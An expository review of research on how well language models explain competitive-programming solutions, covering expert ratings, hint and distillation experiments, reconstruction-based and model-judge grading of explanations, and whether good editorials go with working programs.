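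The ratings covered 50 problems of easy to medium difficulty. The person who wrote each program scored the model's explanation of it from −2 (very poor) to 2 (excellent). Each explanation received one score for each of the seven points and three more for usefulness, clarity and how well the model understood the key idea. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.81 and GPT-4 averaged 1.30.

GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on description. On the three accounts of the program and on usefulness, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.16 and GPT-4 averaged 1.36. The gap was larger on correctness, clarity and grasp of the key idea, where GPT-3.5 scored near or below zero and GPT-4 scored 0.68 to 0.88 higher. GPT-4 therefore probably scored below 1 on these questions, clearly better than GPT-3.5 but well short of "excellent".

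Authors know what idea their program relies on, so they can notice when an explanation omits it, but they can also read the idea into a vague sentence. Each explanation had only one rater, so Li and colleagues could not check whether different experts would agree. The score for "understanding" is an expert's impression of whether the model understood, so it relies on the same inference from explanation to understanding that is in question.

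### What the correctness arguments left out

GPT-3.5's proof for Sign Swap never explained why swaps can move the minus signs to the front. Its answer under "used algorithm" didn't explain this either, and called the program a simple implementation of the problem statement, although the program performs no swaps. The paper's caption credits this explanation with the key idea, perhaps because "negatives on the left" sounds like that idea to a reader who already knows why the minus signs can be moved there.

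Even the one-sentence description is ambiguous, because a new list with the negative elements on the left could mean that the numbers themselves move. Under that reading, [5, −2, 3] becomes [−2, 5, 3] and the answer is "no". The real program moves only the minus sign, so it gets [−5, 2, 3] and outputs "yes".

A second example in the paper's appendix caught out both models. The input is a list of positive whole numbers in ascending order, and the task is to reorder it so that no number equals the sum of all the numbers before it. The core of the expert's program, lightly tidied, is:

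```
if a[0] == a[-1]:
    print("NO")
else:
    print("YES")
    print(a[-1], *a[:-1])
```

The solution moves the largest number, M, to the front and leaves the rest in order, so [3, 3, 6, 6] becomes [6, 3, 3, 6]. If the first and last numbers of the input differ, no number in the new list equals the sum of the numbers before it. The second number is the smallest in the list, so it is less than M. From the third place on, the earlier numbers add up to at least M plus the smallest number. That is more than M, since every number is positive, and no number in the list exceeds M. If the first and last numbers of the input are equal, all the numbers are the same, and the second will equal the first in any order.

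The argument fails if the list can contain a zero. The program would turn [0, 5, 5] into [5, 0, 5], where the last 5 equals 5 + 0.

Both models got top marks for their step-by-step and one-sentence descriptions of the program, but neither used the fact that the numbers are positive. GPT-3.5's proof, which the author scored −2, claimed that the last number of the input never equals the sum of the others, which is false for [1, 2, 3]. GPT-4 argued that the later numbers could cause no problem because the input was in ascending order. But [0, 5, 5] is also in ascending order, and the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion there. GPT-4 also gave a wrong reason for the "NO" case, that the first number equals the sum of no numbers, which is zero. Its proof scored −1.

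### Explanations as hints

Li and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could help a model solve the problems. They gave GPT-3.5 a problem with one part of an explanation as a hint and ran the resulting programs on the hidden tests. The 165 problems dated from October 2021 or later, after both models' training data ended. The researchers also checked that the explanations contained no code.

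| Hint | Pass@1, explained by GPT-3.5 | Pass@1, explained by GPT-4 | Pass@10, explained by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | – | 6.1% |
| Name of the algorithm | 1.8% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Running time | 1.8% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| One sentence | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| Shorter explanation | 6.1% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| Step-by-step description | 13.3% | 15.8% | 42.4% |

With the step-by-step description, GPT-3.5 solved about 70 of the 165 problems, up from 10, when allowed ten attempts at each. Naming the algorithm made no difference, perhaps because the name was often a broad label. For the reordering problem, for example, both models wrote only "greedy algorithm", which means any method that takes whatever looks best at each step.

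Li and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 work through a similar list of points from the problem alone and then write the program. That raised pass@10 only to 9.1%. In most of the failures, the model went wrong very early in its reasoning. So GPT-3.5's responses to such a list were much more useful when it could see the solution.

But a step-by-step description is nearly the program in English. GPT-3.5's description of Sign Swap tells the reader to multiply each absolute value "by -1 if the index is less than h, otherwise by 1". A solver can turn that back into Python without any idea of why it works. The 42.4% therefore shows that the explanation carried information about the solution from the human program to the solver. This requires an accurate description, which is an achievement in itself, but it doesn't require analysis. Similarly, when models tried to reproduce known improvements to machine-learning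 code in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the most useful single hint was pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

The hints mainly steered the solver away from slow methods. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 48.9% exceeded the time limit without a hint, compared with 11.4% with step-by-step descriptions and 14.0% with single sentences. The single sentences also raised the share of wrong answers from 15.6% to 27.9%, probably because one sentence has little room for special cases. So one sentence was often enough to convey which method to use, but not the details of how to carry it out.

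Variety also raised the pass@10 figures. For each problem, the researchers had the model explain ten different human programs, then generated one program from each explanation. When they instead generated ten programs from a single one-sentence explanation, pass@10 was 6.7%, barely above the 6.1% without hints. Most of the gain from one-sentence hints therefore seems to come from using several different ones. The pass@1 figures don't have this problem, and the step-by-step hint still raised that score more than sevenfold.

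GPT-4's much better ratings for understanding made little difference in this experiment. On the first attempt, the solver solved about four more problems with GPT-4's step-by-step descriptions than with GPT-3.5's, about two fewer with its shorter explanations, and the same number with its one-sentence versions. A likely reason is that the researchers never used the proof of correctness as a hint. The useful hints were all descriptions, and the people who wrote the programs had rated the two models' descriptions about equally. A solver with a correct description doesn't need the proof, even if the model got the proof wrong or left it out. The one clear exception was the test that generated ten programs from a single sentence, where the solver solved 10.9% of the problems (about 18) with GPT-4's sentences and 6.7% (about 11) with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 may have been better at choosing what to put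 in one sentence, but the numbers are small.

### Training a solver on explanations

If a model can explain solutions that it can't find, its explanations might teach a model to find more of them. Li and Mooney (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *Distilling Algorithmic Reasoning from LLMs via Explaining Solution Programs*. Only 12% of the programs that GPT-4 wrote for 200 sampled problems were correct, so its own solutions would have been poor training material. Instead, they gave it programs written by people and collected 8,248 editorial-style explanations, which covered how someone might arrive at the idea, the key to the solution, the steps and the common mistakes. Some of these explanations were surely wrong. Li and Mooney expected more errors on the hardest problems and gave the simpler ones more weight in training.

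They then trained GPT-3.5 to write such an explanation from the problem alone. Given a new problem, this "Reasoner" wrote a plan, and an ordinary GPT-3.5 turned it into a program. Neither model saw a human solution to the new problem. This removes the main weakness of the hint experiment, because the Reasoner had no finished solution to paraphrase.

On 246 recent problems, pass@10 was 3.3% (about 8 problems) with an untrained Reasoner and 4.9% (about 12) with the trained one. It rose to 6.1% when the researchers gave the solver only the step-by-step part of the plan. But they chose that part after comparing all the parts on the same test problems, so 6.1% is probably slightly too high. Pass@1 did not improve. The training seems to have made the ten plans more varied, which gave the solver more chances to get a good one.

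One of the test problems asks for the largest sum of a run of neighbouring numbers that alternate between odd and even. For [1, 2, 3] the answer is 6, because the whole list alternates. Nine of ten untrained plans confused odd and even numbers with odd and even positions, and the paper prints a program written from one of these plans that outputs 3. Three of ten trained plans used the condition correctly. Overall, 14% of the programs written from trained plans solved the problem, and none of those written from untrained plans did.

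A gain of four problems could be luck, so Li and Mooney took the 23 problems that either version had solved in earlier runs and generated 100 new plans for each. The trained Reasoner's plans led to solutions for all 23, compared with 14 for the untrained one. The improvement is therefore more likely to be real, though it is still small as a share of all 246 problems. The result is also better evidence than the hint experiment that GPT-4's explanations contained some reasoning that applies to other problems.

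Training GPT-3.5 directly on the human programs, without explanations, lowered pass@10 to 1.6%. This drop may overstate the benefit of explanations, because models usually write out some reasoning before the code, and training on bare programs discourages this. Even without this training, forbidding GPT-3.5 to reason first lowered its score from 3.3% to 2.0%.

### Why a finished solution is easier to explain than to find

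Anyone can check in a few seconds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes longer. Explaining a contest program is similarly easier than writing one, because the program already shows which algorithm to use. A model given a correct program is therefore very unlikely to settle on a wrong algorithm, as it might if it had only the problem.

A model that is given the answer can also explain it without working out how to find it. In an example from *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), a model that has to explain the answer x = −1 may substitute it correctly into the equation without solving for x. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), models wrote reasoning for answers they could already see and tended to take shortcuts to them. Telling the models to ignore the answer made the problem worse. Having them first write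 an abstract skeleton of the reasoning worked better.

People do much the same when they write up solutions. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that people usually solve a problem informally first and then reconstruct the reasoning, often putting the conclusion before the steps that support it. A student can follow every line of such a solution and still wonder how anyone thought of it.

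This advantage is greater for some parts of an explanation than for others. One multiplication confirms the factors of 8,633, but confirming that a program is correct takes an argument about every possible input, which the program doesn't include. The code for the reordering problem shows the whole method, but the reader still has to notice that the numbers must be positive. Seeing the program should therefore help a great deal with description and much less with proof, which matches GPT-3.5's ratings. Programmers can also struggle to understand other people's solutions, which contestants write in a hurry. This is partly why Li and colleagues had authors judge explanations of their own programs.

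Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* that explaining a given correct answer is easier than producing one, and they base a training method for mathematics on this hypothesis. They compare the method to a student getting a problem wrong, studying the correct solution and working out where the attempt failed.

One model plays both teacher and student. The student sees only the problem x and writes an attempt ŷ, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher sees the problem and a correct solution y\*. At each position n in the student's attempt, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token, given what the student has written so far. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average over all positions of

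D( p_T(· | x, y\*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n) ),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, ŷ_<n is the attempt before position n, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student thus gets feedback on every token, whereas the usual reinforcement learning gives it one mark for the whole answer. In tests on competition mathematics, this matched a standard reinforcement-learning method while generating far less text.

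A later audit casts doubt on whether the result shows that a model can turn its grasp of a given solution into an ability to solve. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) notes that the teacher may have an advantage besides the solution, because it can run in a mode that reasons at length while the student runs in one that does not. When both used the same mode, the standard method produced no lasting gains over the starting model. The audit also cites earlier evidence that the solution can bias the teacher towards that particular solution instead of correct reasoning in general. A teacher with this bias would mark down a student's sound attempt if it took a different route. The teacher in this method also never writes an explanation, so even a clear success would be little evidence of how good its explanations are.

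### How far the gap has closed

On contest problems, most of the gap has closed because models have become far better at finding solutions. An OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). None of the 12 human finalists solved two of them. A system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) then scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' time and submission limits, while the best human scored 498.27. The question as posed in 2023 was about solutions that the model could not find, and it is now hard to find a contest problem with such a solution.

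These contests graded programs, not explanations, so they don't show whether analysis has improved as much. Studies from 2025 suggest that it was lagging. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) gave models a contest problem and a human solution and asked how the solution's running time grows with input size, which is one of the analysis points from the 2023 prompt. The correct answers came from running each program on larger and larger inputs and fitting a curve to the times. The best model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 41.4%. DeepSeek-R1 itself solved more than 70% of contest problems on the first attempt.

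Those two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 41.4% uses a strict measure that credits a problem only if the model is right about every solution sampled for it, and the fitted answers matched human judgement only 84% of the time. It is more telling that reasoning models, though far ahead at writing solutions, did barely better than others at this task, leading Llama 4 Maverick by 6.8 points. Chambon and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded these models for solving problems but not for analysing how fast programs run. If so, models in 2025 could often find a fast enough program and still misjudge how fast a given one was, roughly the reverse of 2023.

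In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a given program for an AtCoder problem was correct. For human-written programs, accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder, so the difficulty of a problem still matters when a model is given a program to read. For the models' own programs, accuracy rose again on the hardest problems, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as an ability to recognize their own mistakes. But most of the models' programs for those problems were wrong, so a model could also have scored well by assuming they were wrong.

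The same study gives some of the best evidence that the models' main difficulty was finding the idea. Human editorials raised their pass rates much more than editorials the models wrote themselves. With human editorials for the harder problems, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B performed about equally well, which suggests that the difference in their unaided results came from working out the method rather than writing the code. Both models still failed many of the hard problems even with the editorial.

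Later work on other kinds of problem suggests that a hint can help a model a lot without giving the whole solution. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models solved problems that they had failed unaided after receiving pieces of a worked line of reasoning. But for 68 to 75% of the problems, a model that succeeded with a certain number of pieces could fail with one more. The critical steps tended to come early, and a few steps that set the direction seem to have mattered more than a complete account.

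Hints still help some of the strongest models of late 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 40 puzzles, with and without hints that the puzzles' human authors had posted. Removing the hints lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and most of the loss came from puzzles with at least two hints. These drops amount to only about four and six puzzles, and some answers change between runs by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because overall accuracy on 215 puzzles without hints moved by no more than 1.4 points between runs. So on a few puzzles, these models could use a person's idea that they had not found themselves.

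## How can an explanation be graded?

In the 2023 experiments, programmers rated GPT-4's explanations well above GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4's were hardly more useful as hints. The grading method therefore affects how good an explanation looks.

Most grading uses one of three methods: people rate the explanation, a model tries to rebuild the program from it, or a model judges it against the code or a reference text.

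### Human ratings

Human graders can look for anything included in the marking scheme. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), programmers worked on a task with the coding assistant Copilot and then explained the solution they had implemented. Graders scored each explanation from 0 to 4. An explanation that misstated a central mechanism got 1, and one that omitted it got 2, so accurate detail could not make up for a missing mechanism.

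But the graders compared each answer with the participant's own code, which often doesn't contain the key idea of a contest solution. A grader who had only the Sign Swap program might reasonably give full marks to an answer that never explains why swaps can produce the second list.

Researchers check human grading by having two people mark the same answers. Raw agreement can mislead, because two careless graders who pass nearly everyone will also agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

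κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of answers and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, got 0.80 and 0.83 on two questions when two researchers sorted beginners' answers into incorrect, correct line by line, and correct about the purpose. That is good agreement, but the programs were as simple as reversing a string. Two graders can also agree and both be wrong.

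### The reconstruction test

The reconstruction test grades an explanation by running a program written from it, instead of relying on a grader's opinion. A language model, here called the rebuilder, writes the program without seeing the original code. The explanation passes if the program passes a set of tests.

*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) proposed this reconstruction method for grading students' answers to "explain in plain English" questions. A teacher needs tests for each question but no marked answers. In the paper's evaluation, the method agreed only moderately with human graders. It gives a correct line-by-line description as much credit as a statement of the code's purpose. *Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (Fowler, Emeka and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic graders on 3,064 student answers. Most had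 accuracies of 86 to 88%, and the reconstruction method was slightly more lenient.

The method is popular in teaching partly because students can see the program their words produced. *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (Denny, 2024) used it in an introductory course to teach code reading and prompt writing together. In the course that Smith and colleagues studied, 841 students could submit up to 20 answers per question and saw the generated code and test results each time. Repeated attempts are good practice, but a student who revises an answer until it passes may be learning which wording gets the rebuilder to produce correct code.

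To grade models instead of students, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had one model do both halves. The model describes a piece of code x, then writes new code x̂ from its own description y. The round-trip correctness of x is

RTC(x) = the average of sim(x̂, x) over the descriptions y and the programs x̂ written from them,

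where sim(x̂, x) is 1 if x̂ passes all the tests for x and 0 otherwise. They drew three descriptions of each piece of code, limited to 128 characters, and one program from each.

One example comes from a function that yields the items in a list that haven't appeared recently. Part of its code checks whether the window of recent items is full and, if so, lowers the count for the oldest one. The model's first description followed the counting steps closely but omitted the check, so the code rebuilt from it was wrong. A line-by-line description passes only if it is complete. The second description gave the purpose of the whole block, and the code rebuilt from it passed. The third was false. With one pass in three, the score was 1/3.

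A model graded on whether it can rebuild a program from its own explanation could get a perfect score by copying the code into the explanation. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) guarded against this by deleting any stretch of 20 or more characters that matched the solution and limiting each explanation to the length of the human-written description of the function. Under these rules, GPT-4 wrote correct code for 64.6% of the Python functions from its own explanations and 86.6% from the human descriptions. But some of the failures had little to do with understanding. Models were bad at judging how many characters they had written, and some explanations were cut off midway. StarCoder, an open model, scored zero because it produced more code when asked for an explanation.

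### Self-consistency over several rounds

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the round trip into a chain. A model writes a program from a human description, describes its own program, writes a second program from that description, and so on for up to five rounds. At each round, a computer compares the two programs' outputs on every test, including any error messages. A model can do well even if its first program is wrong, as long as it describes the mistake accurately enough to reproduce it. This suits grading explanations, because a good explanation of a faulty program should include the fault.

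On one set of problems, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the first program about equally well (74.8% and 71.8%), but GPT-4 preserved the program's behaviour through one round trip 84.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GPT-3.5. On a second set, the round-trip rates were close, at 88.7% and 86.4%. That set averaged three tests per problem, compared with 16.5 in the first, so its tests may have missed many differences in behaviour. Its problems may also have been easier to describe.

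Min and colleagues also had people judge whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its programs. The correlation between these judgements and the share of matching outputs was only 0.46. This may be partly because the judges failed any description with a wrong input-output example, even if the rest was right. A rebuilder can ignore a bad example and still write a working program.

More recent models still lose information over repeated rounds. *EVALOOOP* tested 96 models and found that feeding a model's output back to it for up to ten loops typically lowered pass@1 by between 2.65 and 47.62 percentage points. The models that scored best at the start were not always the most stable. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested round trips with no explanation in the middle. Models had to work out by reasoning alone what a compression program would output, then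 reverse it. They often passed each direction separately but failed the combined trip, so a bad explanation isn't always the cause of a failed round trip.

### Passing without the idea and failing with it

Sign Swap shows how the reconstruction test can go wrong in both directions. Consider this explanation:

> Count the negative numbers and call the count h. Make a new list of the absolute values, with a minus sign on the first h of them. Print "yes" if the new list is in non-decreasing order and "no" otherwise.

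Any competent rebuilder can turn this explanation into a working program, but it contains no reason to put the minus signs at the front and no mention of swaps.

Suppose another explanation gives only the key idea, that swaps can move the minus signs anywhere, so the negatives should go first. A rebuilder that also has the problem statement can work out the rest, but it might wrongly require each number to be strictly larger than the one before. Its program would then print "no" for [−2, 2, 2], which is already in order. The program would fail the hidden tests, and the explanation would get no credit even though the rebuilder made the mistake.

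Generating several programs from each explanation reduces the second error, since a careless slip is unlikely to appear in all of them. It doesn't reduce the first, because an explanation that only paraphrases the program will still pass every time, more reliably than one that describes the idea behind it.

This leniency also appears with real models. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, scored summaries of Python functions by rebuilding the code from each summary and measuring how often the rebuilt and original versions gave the same output on automatically generated inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the better scores, 0.88 out of 1. But when Dristi and Dwyer read its summaries, they found that many listed the implementation step by step and reused words from the code. Such summaries help the rebuilder but explain little about why the code works.

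### Subtracting what the rebuilder can do alone

A rebuilder may also succeed without any help from the explanation. If it sees the problem statement, it may just solve the problem. Even a function's name can give the task away, as `is_palindrome` does. Allamanis and colleagues therefore ran a baseline in which they replaced the description with the empty instruction "TODO: Implement." They call the difference the forward lift:

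lift = pass rate with the explanation − pass rate without it.

The following figures are invented. Two rebuilders receive the same explanations of 100 contest problems, along with the problem statements.

| Rebuilder (invented figures) | With explanation | Without explanation | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Strong | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

The strong rebuilder's high score in the first column is very little evidence that the explanations are excellent, because that rebuilder left only 10 points of room for improvement. The weak rebuilder gives a better measurement here, but it will also make more mistakes of the [−2, 2, 2] kind.

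The subtraction also changes real rankings. On the standard HumanEval problems, Gemini Nano 2 had a round-trip score of 18.9% and a lift of 3.7 points, while a version of PaLM 2 had a score of 18.3% and a lift of 9.8 points. Most of the Gemini model's score came from problems it could complete without a description. The lowest-scoring version of PaLM 2 had a score of 8.3% and a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help it.

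Without the subtraction, a round-trip score mostly reflects skill at writing code. Allamanis and colleagues tested seven models and found a correlation of 0.96 between this score and ordinary pass@1 on HumanEval. They present this as evidence that the measure is valid, which is fair for ranking coding models but a drawback for grading explanations. SONAR's correctness score has the same weakness, because Dristi and Dwyer give the rebuilder the function's name and types but subtract no baseline.

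Withholding the problem statement would stop a strong rebuilder from solving the problem independently. But the explanation would then have to specify the whole task, which favours the paraphrase even more. Harder problems are a better choice, though by late 2026 few contest problems are too hard for the strongest models to solve.

A grader must also decide whether the writer and the rebuilder should be the same model. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both so that one model's bad description wouldn't count against another model's coding. But a model may understand its own odd phrasing better than anyone else would. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) instead tests every pairing of writer and reader on symbolic expressions. A writer whose messages fail with most readers is probably at fault, as is a reader that fails with most writers. The same method would work for explanations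 of programs, but it would take many more runs.

### Models as judges

A model judge reads the explanation and marks it without running a program. This takes little work, and a judge can in principle assess a proof, which the reconstruction test can't do. The mark depends heavily on the judge's instructions. One judge prompt reproduced in *ReFEree* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how well a summary matches the code's main functionality and logic. A perfect mark on that scale would not show whether the summary explains why the method is correct.

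Judges can work with or without a reference. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) uses both designs. In one, a strong model writes a reference summary, and the tested model's summaries are scored by their similarity to it. In the other, the strong model decides whether each summary captures the program's intent. A reference gives the judge something definite to check against, but an explanation gets no credit for ideas the reference lacks. If the strong model's reference for Sign Swap only describes the program, an explanation that gives the reason for the method may get a low similarity score.

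Even strong judges are fairly unreliable when they have only the text. Dristi and Dwyer tested pairs of summaries where two human annotators had agreed on which was better. Their rebuilding method picked the more correct summary in 96% of pairs, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges marked each summary separately and a tie counted as a disagreement, so some of the gap may come from judges giving both summaries the same high mark. But a judge that can't tell a correct summary from a less correct one is still not much use as a grader. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had earlier compared model judges with three human raters. Some of the models gave marks that varied so little that the study attributed the pattern to a lack of ability, not to a preference for their own summaries.

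Presentation can also sway judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested model judges on programs in five languages, with and without superficial changes that did not affect the programs' behaviour. In one example, a judge correctly rejected a faulty program, then accepted it after the researchers added a cue suggesting that its author was an authority. All the judges were susceptible, and attempts to reduce the problem did not eliminate it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges may also favour outputs that resemble their own. These studies concern verdicts on code, but verdicts on explanations are probably at least as easy to sway, since an explanation consists entirely of the kind of text that swayed the judges.

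Length is harder to assess, because a longer explanation may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effects of padding and completeness separately, by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. So a general instruction to prefer short answers could make some judges worse. The study also tested several remedies on general chat questions. Only two of the 20 combinations of judge and remedy gave improvements that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those improvements were 11.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

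There is less direct evidence about human graders of code explanations. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites a study in which students found model-written explanations more useful than their classmates' explanations. The students may have been right, so this result doesn't establish a bias towards fluent prose, nor does it show that they would have noticed mistakes in fluent explanations.

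### Scoring the key idea separately

To give marks for the key idea, a grader needs a written statement of it before reading any explanations. For Sign Swap, the statement could have two parts: swaps can move the minus signs to any positions, and they never change the size of the number in each position or how many numbers are negative. An expert should write the statement from the problem, because the program contains neither claim. The grader should accept a different idea if it justifies the same program. Marks for the idea have to be separate from marks for describing the program, or a thorough paraphrase will earn a good total without the idea.

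Automatic measures of how abstract an explanation is don't show whether it explains why the algorithm works. Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o split each student's answer into pieces and match them to lines of code, assuming that a statement of purpose would stay in one piece. After they removed pieces that covered only the function's header, the method agreed with human labels 81% of the time. SONAR has nine programs written from the same summary and treats variety among them as a sign of abstraction. Both methods can detect a line-by-line account. But "it puts the minus signs at the front and checks the order" would pass as abstract on both measures, because it is one piece and leaves the implementation open, even though it doesn't say why those steps work. Vague summaries also produce varied programs. The small model CodeT5 scored higher than most on abstraction and lower on correctness.

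A simple way to check any judge, human or model, is to plant two answers among the real ones, a polished paraphrase that leaves out the key idea and a blunt sentence that states it. If the judge gives the paraphrase any marks for the idea, or marks the blunt sentence down for its style, the marking scheme needs revising. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses a similar control for code, attaching a long self-justifying note to one of two identical programs, so that any preference between them must come from the note or from chance.

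A reconstruction test can help if the rebuilder gets only the problem statement and the sentence with the idea, and if the examiner subtracts the rebuilder's pass rate with the statement alone. The examiner should choose problems that this rebuilder usually fails and read the programs that still don't pass, to distinguish a wrong method from a mistake on a corner case. Even a large improvement would show only that the sentence pointed to the right method, not that the explanation justified it, so someone still has to check the correctness argument.

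Follow-up questions make that check harder to pass with memorized text. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) adapts the viva, an oral exam in which a candidate defends earlier work. After repairing a faulty function, the model must also explain how to repair a transformed version of it. An examiner could do the same with Sign Swap by allowing zeros in the list and asking which step of the argument fails. That question can't be answered from the paraphrase, because it contains no argument.

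## Do better explanations go with solving the problem?

When a model explains its solution before writing the program, the explanation serves as a plan. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems to see whether good plans and working programs came from the same models on the same problems.

### Three conditions

The problems came from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025. Three were exams in a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore, and four were regional contests of the ICPC, the main team competition for university students. Every problem had its full official tests and a gold editorial by someone who had set or tested the problem. The researchers avoided contests hosted on the big judging sites to lower the risk of contamination. This probably worked better for the course exams, whose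 editorials had never been public, than for the regional contests, whose materials are in public repositories.

Each model wrote a C++ program for every problem under three conditions: from the problem alone, from the problem and an editorial the model had first written itself, and from the problem and the gold editorial. The models had one attempt at each problem per condition, so pass@1 is the share of problems solved.

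| Model | Code only | Own editorial | Gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Writing an editorial first made no difference on average, but some models did much better and others much worse. Eight improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 went from solving 24 problems to 38, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 34 to 26. Gold editorials helped all 19 models.

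Hadhoud and colleagues also split each contest's problems into thirds by how many human teams had solved them. On the easiest third, gold editorials raised the average from 41.3% to 59.9%. On the hardest third, they roughly doubled it, but only from 8.0% to 16.5%. GPT-5 gained most on the hardest third, where it solved 11 of 29 problems unaided and 18 with the gold editorial.

### Failing to find the algorithm and failing to implement it

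Hadhoud and colleagues use these scores to separate two kinds of failure. They attribute the gap between a model's score with its own editorial and its score with the gold one to failure to find the algorithm, because only the editorial has changed. They attribute the gap between the gold-editorial score and 100% to failure to implement the algorithm, because the model has been given one that works. By this interpretation, GPT-5 lost about 14 points by not finding the algorithm and 17 by not implementing it, while the average model lost about 15 and 62.

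The 62 points can't all be due to poor coding, though. Gold editorials are written for experienced contestants and leave things out. In one, the only proof given for the central lemma is the word "Exercise." Another leaves the reader to work out the fastest version of the method. A model that fails on such a problem may have failed to fill in a missing idea, which is closer to problem solving than to coding. A few failures had little to do with either skill. In 91 of the 4,731 runs, the model submitted no C++ because it declined the task, used another language, or wrote a long explanation that stopped just before the code.

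DeepSeek-R1 is also hard to fit into this scheme, because it solved 38 problems with its own editorials and 36 with the gold ones. If a gold editorial supplied everything except coding skill, no other editorial should work better. A difference of two problems could be luck, but the gap was larger on the easiest third, where DeepSeek-R1 solved 23 problems with its own editorials and 17 with the gold ones. On the middle third it solved 11 with its own and 15 with the gold ones, and on the hardest third it solved 4 with each.

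One plausible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 could find the algorithm for most easy problems itself, and its own editorial spelled out the steps in more detail than the expert's. Models' editorials were consistently longer than the gold ones. Writing an editorial also gave DeepSeek-R1 an extra round of reasoning that it didn't get when given the expert's text. On the middle third it more often failed to find the algorithm, so the expert's idea helped more than the extra detail. Whatever the reason, the score with gold editorials is not a strict upper bound on what a model could do with a correct explanation. Asking the model to rewrite the gold editorial in its own words before coding would give a fairer estimate.

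A small follow-up experiment suggests that coding was still an obstacle. Four open models could revise their work up to five times. Revising the program after seeing only the judge's verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", helped more than revising the editorial. But the comparison was uneven, because a model revising its editorial had to rely on its own assessment, without learning whether any program had failed.

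### An expert's reading of 22 editorials

Pass rates don't measure how good the editorials were, so Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert read 22 of them, written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the 11 problems of the 2025 course exam. The expert, an International Olympiad in Informatics medalist and ICPC World Finals contestant, did not know which model had written each editorial.

The marking scheme had three parts:

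- For problem understanding, the expert noted whether the editorial got a crucial detail wrong, left one out or added something misleading.
- For the description of the algorithm, the expert chose tags such as "greedy" or "segment tree" and wrote a summary of about 40 words. The expert did the same for the gold editorial.
- For correctness, the expert decided whether the described method would solve every valid input within the time and memory limits. If not, the expert recorded why it failed and how much repair it needed.

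The scheme gives no marks for the proof, so an editorial with a working method and a bad argument for it would still count as correct. This study therefore tests whether a correct plan goes with a working program, and provides much less evidence about correct reasons.

The expert judged 15 editorials correct and 7 incorrect. The table compares these labels with the verdicts on the programs the models then wrote from the editorials.

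| Editorial | Program accepted | Program failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 22 |

Suppose the labels had nothing to do with the verdicts. The chance that all 12 accepted programs would fall among the 15 correct editorials is then

C(15, 12) / C(22, 12) = 455 / 646,646 ≈ 0.0007.

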